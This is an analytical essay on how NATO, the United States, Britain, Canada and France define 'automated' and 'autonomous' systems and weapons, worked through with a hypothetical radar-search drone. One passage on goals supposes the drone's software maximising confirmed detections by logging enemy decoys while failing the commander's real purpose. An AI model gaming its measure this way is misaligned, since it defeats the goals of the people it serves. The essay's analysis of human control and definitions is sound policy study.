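# Official definitions of autonomous systems and the meaning of predictability in military doctrine

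## What separates automated from autonomous, and who writes the definitions?

NATO defines an automated system as one that responds to inputs by following predetermined rules to a predictable outcome. It defines an autonomous system as one that decides and acts toward goals, and within limits, that people have set, and whose course of action may be unpredictable. Both can run for hours without anyone touching the controls, but they differ in how much of their behaviour people specified beforehand. Armed forces, defence ministries, engineering bodies and diplomats have each written their own definitions of these terms, and the definitions do not match.

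### One search, flown three ways

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft has orders to find a radar somewhere inside a 40 km by 40 km box within two hours. It flies at 160 km/h, and its sensor covers a strip of ground 5 km wide. Covering the whole box takes eight parallel legs of 40 km, or 320 km in total. The aircraft can fly exactly that far in two hours, which leaves no time for turns.

A pilot at a ground station can fly this search remotely, watching the sensor picture and turning back for a second look whenever a signal seems promising. The aircraft is then unmanned but not autonomous, because the pilot makes the decisions. In *Autonomous Systems*, a collection of essays that a NATO headquarters published around 2015, Williams and Scharre caution against confusing the two. The contributors wrote for themselves, not for the alliance. Williams points out in his chapter that the aircraft is only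 one part of a system. A Predator drone carries nobody, but the system also includes an operator and a large crew on the ground.

The same aircraft can also fly the search from a fixed plan. Before take-off, a planner loads the eight legs as waypoints and adds a few rules: if the sensor registers a radar signal above a set strength, record the position and carry on; if fuel falls below a set level, go home. Anyone who has the plan and knows how long the aircraft has been flying can estimate its position. After fifty minutes, it has flown about 133 km and is about 13 km along the fourth leg, depending on the wind. The planner also knows how the aircraft will respond to a signal, because the planner wrote the rule.

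Or the planner can give software the box, the deadline and a list of prohibitions (do not leave the box, do not descend below a given height) and let it work out the route. Twelve minutes in, the sensor registers a faint signal. The aircraft breaks off its sweep and crosses the box to take a bearing from a second angle. The radar then shuts down, and the software reorders the rest of the search to favour the valley where the two bearings meet. "Decide" and "choose" here mean only that the software computes a route from what the sensors have registered and the aircraft flies it. If the limits work as designed, the planner can still say that the aircraft will be inside the box at minute fifty, but not where in the box it will be.

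Air forces have long given people this kind of freedom. NATO's *Glossary of Terms and Definitions* (2019) still includes a 1975 entry for "advisory control", under which the aircraft commander chooses the speed, altitude and heading, while controllers supply the tactical picture and warn of hazards. The controllers know the aircraft's task but not the path it will take. In the search aircraft, software makes the choices that the commander would make under advisory control.

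Israel's Harpy already hunts radars this way, searching a wide area for enemy radars and flying into one that meets its target parameters. Scharre's chapter in Williams and Scharre lists Turkey, South Korea, China and India among the buyers. The search aircraft described here only finds and reports, unless someone arms it.

The line between automation and autonomy is less clear than it appears from the three flights. Scharre describes a scale of complexity that runs from "automatic" devices such as tripwires and toasters, through "automated" ones that follow more elaborate rules, to "autonomous" ones whose behaviour nobody could directly predict by inspecting the code. He adds that the scale has no clear boundaries and that people will label the same machine differently. For example, a planner could give the waypoint aircraft a rule to circle any signal it detects, then a rule for choosing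 between two signals, then fifty more. The aircraft would still follow a rule at every step, but at some point the planner could no longer work out its track in advance.

Williams instead defines an automatic system as one that turns a restricted set of inputs into fixed outputs, and an autonomous system as one that will not always produce the same output under the same conditions. But he thinks this distinction is "almost irrelevant" to deciding how much human control a system should have, and that what matters is the level of human control itself. Landmines support his view, since they are very simple machines that nobody supervises once they are armed.

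### In, on and out of the loop

Three stock phrases describe that level of control. With a human "in the loop", the machine performs a function, then stops and waits for a person before continuing. For example, the search aircraft finds a likely radar and circles until an operator confirms it. With a human "on the loop", the machine continues by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human "out of the loop", the machine performs the function and nobody can intervene, perhaps because an enemy has jammed the radio link.

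The phrases apply to tasks, and one flight can involve all three. The operator may have no control over the aircraft's small steering corrections, supervise its choice of search area, and have to approve any report that would trigger an artillery strike. For this reason, Scharre considers it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the function. Even in a self-driving car, for example, the passenger picks the destination. Scharre also distinguishes the human's role from both the machine's sophistication and the task's risk. A toaster and a mine both use simple switches with the human out of the loop, but the mine kills people.

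Weapons with a human on the loop were common well before the current debate. In 2015, Scharre counted at least 30 nations that had or were developing defensive systems that can engage incoming missiles, rockets or shells under human supervision. A mass attack with little warning leaves no time for a person to approve every shot. But a supervisor with two seconds to react still counts as "on the loop", so the phrase can describe someone who has very little control.

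### Official documents and their force

A definition carries the authority of the document it sits in, and the kinds of document differ a good deal.

Doctrine is official guidance on how forces operate. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine Development* (2019) describes it as fundamental principles that guide military action and states that it is "authoritative but requires judgement in application". Officers use it to think about an operation, but they can depart from the doctrine. NATO arranges its doctrine in three levels, from a single capstone publication at the top to manuals of tactics and procedures at the bottom.

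In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre writes the definitions. It adopts a NATO publication whole, adds British passages to it, or writes a national one where NATO has nothing it can use. The centre also issues "joint doctrine notes", which are meant to start a discussion. A note must comply with policy but has no formal endorsement, so a definition in a note has less authority than the same definition in a full doctrine publication.

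Policy is a directive that, in NATO's account, "states what is to be done and what is not to be done". An officer who departs from doctrine may be using good judgement, but departing from policy is disobedience. The best-known policy in this field is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, first issued in 2012. Scharre led the group that drafted it.

Technical standards are agreed specifications, test methods or vocabularies. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publish them so that makers, buyers and testers use words in the same way. Most are voluntary unless a contract or regulation makes them compulsory.

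Certification is an authority's formal finding, based on evidence, that a system meets stated requirements. Before the search aircraft flies over a town, an airworthiness authority will want evidence that it stays inside its assigned area and lands where it should.

In a legal weapons review, government lawyers examine a new weapon before the armed forces adopt it and ask whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. They would certainly review the search aircraft if it carried a warhead. If it carried only a sensor, they might review it, depending on what the state counts as a weapon or a means of warfare.

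Treaty negotiators also write definitions. The parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which had earlier banned or regulated blinding lasers and incendiary weapons, held the first multilateral talks on autonomous weapons in 2014. A definition binds states only if they join a treaty that contains it, but even in a draft it determines which weapons a future ban would cover, so delegations fight over the wording.

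### How a term travels

NATO has been standardising its military vocabulary since February 1954. For decades its main reference was a printed glossary, AAP-06. Since June 2015 it has been NATOTerm, an online database of more than 20,000 terms and definitions, only some of which appear in the glossary. In April 2026, NATO was still issuing a glossary of abbreviations as a dated extract from the database (NATO, 2026).

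NATO labels an entry "NATO Agreed" when the member nations have approved it by consensus, in English and in French. NATO also has a "silence procedure", under which a text passes unless a member objects by a given date. An agreed definition is therefore wording that every member accepted, or at least did not object to, but not necessarily the wording any one of them would have chosen. The 2019 glossary lists "autonomy" among its new entries.

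Not everything in the database has that status. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Terminology Supplement to NATOTerm* (2023) explains the four labels for British staff:

| Label in NATOTerm | What it means | Advice to British writers |
|---|---|---|
| NATO Agreed (green) | The entry has passed through NATO's formal approval | Use it wherever possible instead of a British equivalent |
| NATO Adopted (blue) | NATO has reproduced another body's definition, for instance from the UN or ISO | Expect a more technical or specialist meaning |
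| Not NATO Agreed (yellow) | NATO publications often use the entry, but it has had no formal approval | Use with caution |
| NATO Cancelled (red) | The entry is no longer valid and remains for research | Do not use |

Anyone who quotes NATOTerm as the alliance's view of a word should look at the colour first.

The ministry also gives its staff an order of precedence for definitions: the *Concise Oxford English Dictionary*, then NATOTerm, then the British supplement. The web page for the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Terminology Supplement to NATOTerm (JDP 0-01.1)* (2011), last updated in March 2025, gives the same order. An officer writing doctrine about the search aircraft could rely on the dictionary for "radar" and must then use its definition without embellishing it. The general senses of "autonomous" that Williams collected concern self-governing countries, agents who act on principles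 of their own choosing, and organisms that live independently of others. None of these helps people who have to share airspace with the aircraft, so the officer would turn to NATOTerm. If NATO had no suitable entry, the officer would check the supplement, and if that had none either, could propose a new British term to a panel drawn from the services and commands.

In 2023 the ministry also removed "no-fire area" and "organised crime" from its supplement because NATO had agreed its own entries for them. In the United States, the Joint Chiefs of Staff assign a Defense Department terminologist to align terms across joint doctrine. In Canada, the Department of National Defence's *DAOD 6004-0, Defence Terminology* gives one senior official the power to approve terms for the whole department and the armed forces, and lets commanders approve terms specific to their own areas.

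An agreed definition has little force on its own. NATO states in the glossary that its definitions "do not establish or modify NATO policy and doctrine" and only help to express them more clearly, a statement that NATO (2021) repeated in a later edition. If the allies rewrote the entry for "autonomous", no aircraft would gain or lose permission to fly. But NATO also requires its documents to use agreed terms. Once a policy or doctrine publication contains the word, officers will interpret the rule using the definition, so a change of wording in the database can change what the rule covers.

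### What hangs on a label

If a ministry requires senior officials to approve every "autonomous" aircraft before trials but lets "automated" ones go through the ordinary process, the makers of the search aircraft have a reason to describe its route planner as a long list of rules, which in a sense it is. The label then determines who approves the aircraft and which tests it faces, although the machine is the same. Definitions also affect how much a government gives up when it pledges never to field "fully autonomous weapons". The pledge is a substantial restriction if the phrase covers weapons like the Harpy, but it restricts almost nothing if the phrase covers only machines that nobody has yet built.

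The meaning of "drone" has nearly reversed. Older editions of the NATO glossary defined a drone as an uncrewed vehicle that carries out its mission without outside guidance. NATO has since deleted the entry, and newspapers use the word for aircraft that pilots steer by remote control from the ground. A reader who applied the old definition to a report of a drone strike would conclude that the aircraft had flown the mission by itself.

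Williams would replace "autonomous system" with "system with autonomous functions". The phrase is clumsier, but a writer who uses it has to say which functions are autonomous. In the search aircraft, only the choice of route is autonomous. People set the search box and the deadline, and decide whether to look for a radar at all.

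## What does NATO's definition say, clause by clause?

NATO defined "autonomous" against the advice of a study led by one of its own headquarters. The study was part of a joint programme of 19 nations, NATO and the European Union. The resulting policy guidance, *Autonomy in Defence Systems* (Kuptel and Williams, 2014), advised governments not to define "autonomous system" at all. Kuptel and Williams argued that a machine is not autonomous in the literal sense. They compared the label to "radio-enabled", which might have been useful when radios were new but would now describe practically every military platform.

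Kuptel and Williams instead defined "autonomous functioning" as completing a task without human intervention, through behaviour that arises when computer programming interacts with the outside world. This behaviour may include problem solving, adaptation and learning. They called the behaviour of automated functions "deterministic and largely predictable". In discussing autonomy, they described the surroundings as unpredictable, writing that autonomous functions help systems reach their goals in "unpredictable and unstructured environments".

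Williams's 2015 chapter shows how hard the definition was to draft. He listed seven characteristics of an autonomous agent: it has goals, and it senses, interprets, reasons, decides, evaluates and adapts. A workshop of specialists discussed the list at length but reached no consensus. The list also fitted animals and insects, so computer scientists at the workshops wanted the definition to include programming.

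*Platform Autonomy* (Besser and Göge, 2015), which drew on the work of a NATO science panel, also leaves unpredictability out of its definition. It defines autonomy as a platform's capability to accomplish a pre-defined mission, with or without further human involvement. It classes cruise missiles as automation because people locate the target and decide to destroy it before launch.

### From "autonomy" to "autonomous"

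The "autonomy" entry in NATO's *AAP-06* (2019) is dated 25 February 2019. The same glossary has a 1973 entry for "autonomous operation", in which the autonomous party is a unit commander who takes full responsibility for weapons and targets, either on orders or because all communications have failed. The glossary has no entry for "automated".

NATO issued the next edition on 18 December 2020. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) reproduce that edition's new entries for "automated" and "autonomous" in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The table shows the 2019 and 2020 wording side by side.

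| Element | "Autonomy" (2019) | "Autonomous" (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | has the "ability to function" | "decides and acts" |
| Goals | "in accordance with desired goals" | "to accomplish desired goals" |
| Limits | "within parameters established by programming" | "within defined parameters" |
| Human involvement | "without outside intervention" | no mention |
| Information | "acquired knowledge and an evolving situational awareness" | the same words |
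| Course of action | no mention | "optimal but potentially unpredictable" |

The glossary gives a date for each entry, and sometimes a committee's initials, but no reasons, so any account of why the wording changed is an inference. One possible source is a 2012 British Ministry of Defence definition, quoted by Williams. It already described a system capable of "deciding a course of action", and added that an autonomous aircraft's overall activity would be predictable although its individual actions might not be. The only evidence for this link is the close resemblance between the definitions.

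The new wording was still in force in 2022, when British air power doctrine, *JDP 0-30*, reproduced both entries as "NATO Agreed". NATO can revise its online database at any time, so the database is the place to check the current text. Agreeing on the wording did not settle the matter for the allies, since the summary of NATO's Autonomy Implementation Plan lists "a shared understanding and characterisation of autonomous systems" among the outcomes NATO hopes to reach.

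"Decides" is the most contentious of the new words. Kuptel and Williams had warned that describing machines in human terms confuses people about what the machines can do. Israel raised a different objection in a 2018 diplomatic statement, quoted by Taddeo and Blanchard, which insisted that humans always make the decisions and that nobody should regard autonomous weapons as "deciding" anything.

Dropping "without outside intervention" matters more in practice. The 2019 wording could leave a reader unsure whether the search aircraft stops being autonomous when an operator redirects it at minute thirty. Strictly, it stays autonomous, because the entry describes an ability, and the aircraft keeps that ability while someone else is steering. The 2020 wording avoids the question because it doesn't mention people. An aircraft with a supervisor watching every turn can qualify, and so can one with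 no radio link, so a reader can't tell from the label whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. Taddeo and Blanchard want definitions to separate autonomy from human control in roughly this way, since a machine that does not need intervention may still allow it.

With "programming" also removed, nothing in the entry is specific to machines. A trained sheepdog decides and acts to achieve its handler's goals within a given field, using what it has learned and what it can see, and its handler cannot predict its route. An infantry platoon with a mission order does much the same. Only the word "system" excludes the dog and the platoon, and it does so weakly, because military systems often include people.

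### Goals and limits

The phrase "desired goals" doesn't specify whose goals they are. In the radar search, the air commander wants strike aircraft to get through safely, the planner wants the radar's position, and the software maximises a number, perhaps confirmed detections per hour. These goals normally agree, but an enemy can make them conflict by scattering cheap decoy transmitters around the search box. The search aircraft would then score very well by logging decoys, while the strike aircraft would still run into the radar.

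Taddeo and Blanchard object that the phrase could refer to political, organisational, strategic or tactical goals, or to goals that the system has or acquires. Earlier definitions specified whose goals the system pursues. In one that Williams collected, a system acts according to "its own goals", while in another, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, it pursues goals assigned by its human operators.

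The entry covers every kind of autonomous system, including supply trucks and mine-hunting boats as well as weapons, so it arguably has to be general. Taddeo and Blanchard grant that NATO was not defining weapons, but they find the wording too generic even for autonomous systems as a whole. The entry's breadth explains why it doesn't list goals, but not why it doesn't say who sets them, because "goals set by people" would fit a truck as well as a missile. NATO might answer that its drafting manual, *AAP-77*, bars policy from definitions, and that a rule about who may set a machine's goals is arguably policy.

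NATO's definition also doesn't say who defines the "defined parameters". For the search aircraft, the commander would draw the box and set the deadline, an airspace authority would fix the minimum height, and the manufacturer would limit how steeply the aircraft can bank. *JDP 0-30* partly answers the question for British weapons by stating that a person is always involved in setting the parameters.

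The 2020 wording covers very different ways of keeping the aircraft within its limits. The software might consider only routes that lie inside the box. It might instead subtract points from any route that crosses the boundary, in which case a strong enough signal outside the box could outweigh the penalty. Or a separate device might watch the aircraft's position and turn it back. This device would have to act early, because an aircraft heading straight for the boundary at 160 km/h needs about 350 m to turn away at 30 degrees of bank. All three designs also depend on the aircraft's estimate of its own position. If the enemy jams satellite navigation, the estimated position may be inside the box while the aircraft is outside it.

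### Knowledge and awareness

"Acquired knowledge" covers at least four ways the search aircraft can gain knowledge. Technicians load a terrain map and a library of radar signals before take-off. Engineers may have trained the signal-recognition software on thousands of recordings months earlier. During the flight, the aircraft stores the bearings it has taken and the strips it has covered. Its software might also adjust itself after each mission, so that the tenth search differs from the first even over the same ground. Only this last kind is in-service learning, which is far harder to test than a map.

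According to Williams, a 2004 study by a working group of the NATO Industrial Advisory Group sorted systems into four levels: remotely controlled, automated, autonomous without learning, and autonomous with learning. A system at the top level could modify its own rules, but only within overarching rules that it could not change. The group placed nearly all the uncrewed aircraft of the time on the two lowest levels. The 2020 entry does not distinguish between the two highest levels. Taddeo and Blanchard do not read its phrase "acquired knowledge" as a reference to learning in service. Of the twelve definitions they compare, they find that only the French and Chinese ones stress a capacity to adapt.

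They also complain that "situational awareness" could mean a grasp of the system's immediate surroundings or of the wider strategic picture. NATO's own glossary makes the problem worse. The 2019 edition lists "situational awareness" as the preferred term for "battlespace awareness", and it defines "battlespace" to include terrain, weather, friendly and enemy forces, the electromagnetic spectrum and health hazards. The search aircraft holds data only on its position, its fuel, the ground below and the signals it has received, so it would not register a ceasefire that began at minute forty.

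If "evolving situational awareness" is read more narrowly, so that up-to-date data on position and fuel are enough, the aircraft qualifies again, but so do other machines. The aircraft that flies fixed waypoints also qualifies, because it needs those data to follow its legs and to determine when to return.

### Optimal by which measure?

A course of action can be optimal only by some measure, and the entry does not specify one. Suppose the search aircraft spends fifteen minutes crossing the box for its second bearing. It could have flown a whole 40 km leg in that time, so an eighth of the box will go unsearched. If the measure is area covered, the detour is a mistake. If it is the chance of finding the radar before the deadline, the detour is right whenever the second bearing raises that chance by more than the lost strip lowers it. If it is the aircraft's survival, the best course may be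 to stay well clear of the signal, since missiles may be guarding the radar. A programmer may have picked the measure years before the flight, without the commander knowing there was a choice.

Taken literally, "optimal" also excludes too much. Route-planning software often settles for a good route it can compute in time, and Williams includes random search among the methods an autonomous agent might use. An aircraft that turns toward a decoy has not taken the best course, but nobody would say it had stopped being autonomous. *AAP-77* warns against definitions so restrictive that they exclude things that belong to the concept. The sensible reading is that the software chooses among courses of action by some measure of merit, whether or not it finds the best one.

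### The contrast with "automated"

NATO's automated system follows "a predetermined set of rules to provide a predictable outcome". The phrase joins two properties that can come apart.

Fixed rules can produce results that nobody foresaw. Suppose the waypoint aircraft also has a rule that it flies toward any radar signal it detects, and it starts halfway between two radars that are 30 km apart and transmit in turn for five minutes each. It will fly about 13 km toward one radar before that radar goes silent and the other comes on, and then it will turn round. It will keep flying back and forth, reaching neither, until the fuel rule requires it to return home. The aircraft has obeyed every rule, but its behaviour may baffle the planner who wrote them.

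Conversely, the route-planning software in the autonomous version can be entirely fixed code. If an engineer records everything the sensors registered, restores the software's starting state (including the seed of any random numbers it uses) and feeds the inputs back in the same order, the software will compute the same route. In that sense, it too follows predetermined rules in response to inputs. But the engineer can't predict the route this way, because the sensor record exists only after the flight.

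Williams considers a version of this objection in a footnote, that autonomous processes may only be very complicated automatic ones. He answers that truly self-governing systems must use adaptive methods that let them learn. But a learning method is also a program, so the system's behaviour still follows rules, although learning makes it harder to foresee. An engineer who had kept the method's data and starting state could replay the learning too.

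NATO also applies predictability to different things in the two entries, to the *outcome* for "automated" and to the *course of action* for "autonomous". The planner of the waypoint flight knows the aircraft's track in advance but not whether it will find the radar, which has to be transmitting as the aircraft passes. If finding the radar is the outcome, this automated aircraft has an unpredictable outcome. The autonomous aircraft has an unpredictable track but may well have a better chance of success. The definition of "automated" therefore works only if "outcome" means the machine's immediate response to an input, such as recording a position when a signal exceeds the threshold.

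*AAP-77* calls for consistent wording across related definitions, so that readers can work out from them how the concepts are related. Readers can't do that here, because one system could satisfy both entries. Earlier drafters were more careful about prediction. Kuptel and Williams wrote "largely predictable", and the 2012 British definition of an automated system called its output predictable "if the set of rules under which it operates is known". NATO's version has neither qualification.

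### Three readings of "potentially unpredictable"

Unpredictability depends on the observer, but the entry does not specify one. An operator with a live display, unlike the planner, knows where the aircraft is in the box but cannot predict where it will turn next. The enemy's radar crew knows the least, which is an advantage of searching this way. "Potentially unpredictable" describes the course of action, so it applies to the aircraft's steps and does not permit it to change its goal or leave the box.

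The phrase could still be read in three ways. It could state a necessary feature, so that a system whose steps everyone can foresee is not autonomous. It could state a permitted feature, so that a system can be autonomous whether or not it surprises people. Or it could be a warning to users that doesn't affect which systems count as autonomous.

A warning is the least plausible reading, because *AAP-77* keeps policy, doctrine and procedure out of definitions and puts any essential additional information in a note. Advice to expect surprises would belong in a manual for operators.

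The same rules favour reading unpredictability as a necessary feature. A definition should contain only what is needed to tell one concept from another, and *AAP-77* reserves clauses beginning with "that" for essential information. The phrase about unpredictability is inside such a clause ("a system that decides and acts"). If unpredictability were optional, it would not help distinguish the concept, so by NATO's own principles the phrase should not be there. The neighbouring entry also supports this reading, because "predictable" in one and "unpredictable" in the other look like a deliberate contrast.

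Still, the wording best fits a reading in which unpredictability is allowed but not required. "Optimal but potentially unpredictable" is phrased as a concession, like "effective but potentially expensive", which doesn't make expense a condition of being effective. Drafters who wanted to require unpredictability could have left out "potentially".

If unpredictability is necessary for autonomy, an aircraft can also stop being autonomous without any change to its software. This would happen if the commander shrank the search box to a single strip 5 km wide, which would leave the software one sensible route. The aircraft would still count as autonomous if the potential for unpredictability were enough, since it would surprise its planner in a wider box. But the waypoint aircraft shuttling between two radars has that potential too, so this requirement would not separate autonomous from automated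 systems. The distinction would then depend on the word "decides", and NATO's entry does not explain what deciding involves.

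## How do national armed forces define autonomy?

Suppose the search aircraft carries a warhead, and its software may attack any radar it finds inside the box while an operator watches with an abort button. It is an autonomous weapon under the US directive, but it was not autonomous under Britain's 2017 doctrine. France would call it partially autonomous, and China would probably consider it an acceptable weapon. The four governments could agree on every fact about the aircraft and still classify it differently, because their definitions differ. NATO's entry does not explain what it means for a machine to decide. National definitions variously require a machine to pick a target, understand an order, compose a plan, or learn something nobody taught it.

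### Picking the target: the United States

The US definition covers only weapons and is based on a single function. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest published version of Directive 3000.09, calls a weapon autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention" from its operator. Selecting a target means identifying it for engagement, by any method. A weapon that uses a neural network trained on a million radar signals qualifies, and so does one that uses a receiver with a fixed threshold, provided nobody has to approve the attack.

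The 2012 version, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, had "human operator" where the current text has "operator". *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* notes the deletion. The 2023 glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", so the change makes no formal difference, although it could suggest that software may now count as the operator.

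The armed search aircraft has an abort button, so it could belong to a subset that the department calls operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems. These must be designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This requirement is stricter than "on the loop", which also covers a supervisor who has no time to prevent the damage. The weapon is autonomous in both cases because it can attack without anyone's approval.

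A semi-autonomous weapon system, by contrast, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive allows it to find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones, time its shot and guide itself to the target, as long as a person has chosen what to hit. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine sent quadcopters against airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the drones could adjust their course after losing the radio link and could identify and prioritise targets by computer vision, but operators made the final selection on their screens, which would make the drones semi-autonomous.

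The directive calls a weapon autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets alone, and semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to engage only targets an operator has selected, so one weapon can meet both definitions. The Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission cycle by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each target. The directive partly resolves this overlap by requiring any weapon with both modes to go through the approvals for autonomous weapons. Outsiders can still examine a weapon or its wreckage without learning which mode its users chose. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the possible use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous,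 but the manufacturer disputes this and maintains that a human operator performs its strike missions.

The phrase "specific target group" is also unclear. The directive's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A Just Security article describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected, and the glossary does not settle the question. The article also criticizes the Pentagon for not saying how narrowly an operator must define a group. That is a little unfair, since the glossary explicitly rules out a general class of targets and even a particular model of tank. An operator who tells the search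 aircraft to attack "any radar of this type in the box" has therefore not selected a target group, and the aircraft is autonomous.

None of these definitions includes predictability. A reader of the Harpy's brochure can foresee what it will attack, yet Just Security describes the weapon as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's test. The directive does, however, require predictability. Weapons must "function as anticipated", and testers must look for unanticipated emergent behaviour.

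The directive does rely on prediction indirectly, however. It counts some "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous even when they lock on to a target only after launch, provided that crews follow procedures to maximise the chance that, when the seeker switches on, nothing is in its view except what the operator selected. The label therefore depends on how well the crew can predict what will be in view. Suppose a crew fires at a radar mounted on a lorry, and the missile takes four minutes to arrive. At 30 km/h, the lorry covers 2 km in that time, which may be enough to take it out of the seeker's view and bring a different vehicle in. The crew would not have this doubt if they fired the same missile from close range.

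The directive also limits the definition's reach by excluding mines and unarmed platforms. Mines might otherwise meet the definition, which does not consider how sophisticated a system is. The search aircraft in its original form only finds and reports, so the directive does not cover it, however sophisticated its route planner is.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Nearly six weeks after that deadline, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on these questions at the Pentagon, still linked to the 2023 text as the department's definition in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. The 2023 wording is therefore the one to use until the department publishes another.

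Specialists disagree about what the new version should cover. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Horowitz and Kahn do not count software that recommends targets to a commander, because people then decide whether to go ahead and pass the target to the weapon's operator. Their definition is easier to apply, but like any definition based on who selects the target, it is weak where human selection becomes a formality. Under the directive, an operator who accepts a computer's suggestion after two seconds has "selected" the target just as much as one who studied it for an hour, and the missile that follows is semi-autonomous in both cases.

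*So Just What Is a Killer Robot* describes the American definition of an autonomous weapon as the most commonly cited state definition, and one that others have used as a starting point.

### Understanding the order: Britain, 2011 to 2022

Britain set a much higher threshold for autonomy. A 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft described an autonomous system as one that understands higher-level intent, and added that such systems would in effect be self-aware. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) replaced the note and made its definition full doctrine. Under this definition, an autonomous system "is capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It takes appropriate action to bring about a desired state, based on that understanding and its perception of its surroundings. It can choose among alternatives without depending on human oversight, although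 a human may still oversee it.

In military usage, intent is the purpose behind an order. The planner orders the aircraft to find a radar, but the commander's purpose is to get strike aircraft through safely. If the strike aircraft turned for home at minute seventy, a human scout who knew this purpose would realise that nobody needed the radar's position any more, or would at least ask. The route-planning software would keep searching until the deadline or the fuel rule ended the flight. The search aircraft is therefore not autonomous by the 2017 test, even if its route surprises people.

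The aircraft is not clearly automated either. The ministry defined an automated system as one that follows predefined rules, so that anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. But a planner who knew every line of the search software could not predict where the aircraft would be at minute fifty, because its position depends on signals it has yet to receive. Britain's two definitions therefore left a gap that many modern machines fall into, whereas NATO's overlap. The 2011 note had no such gap, because it classified as automated any system that followed rules and lacked a human level of situational understanding, whatever its maker called it.

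Predictability plays a different role in the British definition than in NATO's. The 2017 British text uses "understanding" to distinguish autonomous from automated systems, and treats predictability as a consequence: an autonomous aircraft's overall activity "will be predictable", although its individual actions may not be. The idea is familiar in armies. A commander who orders a trusted captain to hold a bridge can't say where the captain will put the machine guns, but can be fairly sure that the company will be defending the bridge in the morning, because the captain understands the purpose of the order. NATO's later definition kept the unpredictability of individual actions but dropped both the reference to understanding and the statement that overall activity will be predictable.

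The ministry warned its staff that manufacturers often describe systems as autonomous that the British forces would call automated. It said the British definitions mattered because its policy on autonomous weapons and its interpretation of international law depended on them. The policy was that Britain "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and has no intention of developing them". The ministry added that such systems did not yet exist and might never exist.

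British diplomats had taken the same position at the UN weapons talks in Geneva in April 2016. They described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that would understand what a commander intended and why. They said its output could at times be unpredictable and that it would not merely follow a pattern of rules within defined parameters.

In 2022, British air power doctrine adopted NATO's entries, in which an autonomous system decides and acts "within defined parameters". The 2016 statement had used that phrase to help describe machines that were *not* autonomous. Because it included the word "merely", the 2016 statement can be read as denying only that an autonomous weapon would be a rule-follower, leaving open that it might do something more sophisticated within limits that people had set. Both texts could then be true of an extremely capable machine, but they still classify ordinary machines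 differently. The search aircraft works out a route inside a box without understanding why anyone wants the radar found, so it fits the 2022 definition of autonomy but not the 2016 description.

### Composing a plan: Canada

Canada's definition comes closest to explaining what a machine does when it decides. It calls a system autonomous if it can independently compose and select among various courses of action to achieve goals, based on its knowledge and understanding of the world, itself and the situation. Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce this definition from government material on autonomous systems for defence. The wording is almost identical to that in a 2016 study of autonomy by the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. The board called a system automated, rather than autonomous, if it is governed by prescriptive rules that allow no deviation.

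The word "compose" usefully distinguishes building a course of action from choosing one. If a planner loads two complete routes and the aircraft takes the northern one when the wind is from the south, it has selected a course of action but not composed one. When the search software builds a new route around two bearings, it has done both. The Canadian test also describes a capability, so it can be applied to a case that is difficult to classify under NATO's wording. If the commander shrinks the search box to a single strip, the aircraft has only one sensible route and its behaviour is predictable, but it remains autonomous under the Canadian test because it can still compose routes.

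The definition does not mention predictability and does not need to, because a machine that composes its own plans will often be hard to predict anyway. The word "understanding" is the definition's weak point, since a reader could take it in the strong British sense. The context suggests a less demanding sense, in which the system has to understand the world, itself and the situation, but not the commander's purpose. For the search aircraft, a terrain map, a fuel reading and a record of signals would arguably be enough.

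The United States therefore has two official definitions of autonomy, which can classify the same weapon differently. A simple weapon that flies a preset pattern and dives at the first matching radar signal is an autonomous weapon under the directive, because it selects and engages its target. Under the board's wording it is only automated, because it does not compose a plan. The directive governs which weapons need senior approval, while the board was advising on technology worth buying. Each definition suits its purpose but causes problems when someone quotes it in an argument about the other.

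### Learning beyond the limits: France and China

France at first set a threshold as high as Britain's but used a different criterion. In a paper for the UN talks in 2016, it described lethal autonomous weapons as systems that did not yet exist. They would operate with no human supervision, meaning no communication or control link with the chain of command. They would move, adapt to their surroundings, aim and fire without anyone's approval, and would most likely be able to teach themselves. An abort button is enough to exclude the search aircraft from this definition.

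In 2021 the ethics committee of the French armed forces ministry distinguished between fully and partially autonomous lethal weapons. It defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own operating rules beyond the framework that people have set for its use, and can act without the military command assessing the situation. A partially autonomous weapon performs tasks such as identifying and engaging targets, but the command assigns those tasks after assessing the situation, and sets limits on time, place and action. The committee advised France to renounce fully autonomous weapons and accepted partially autonomous ones under conditions.

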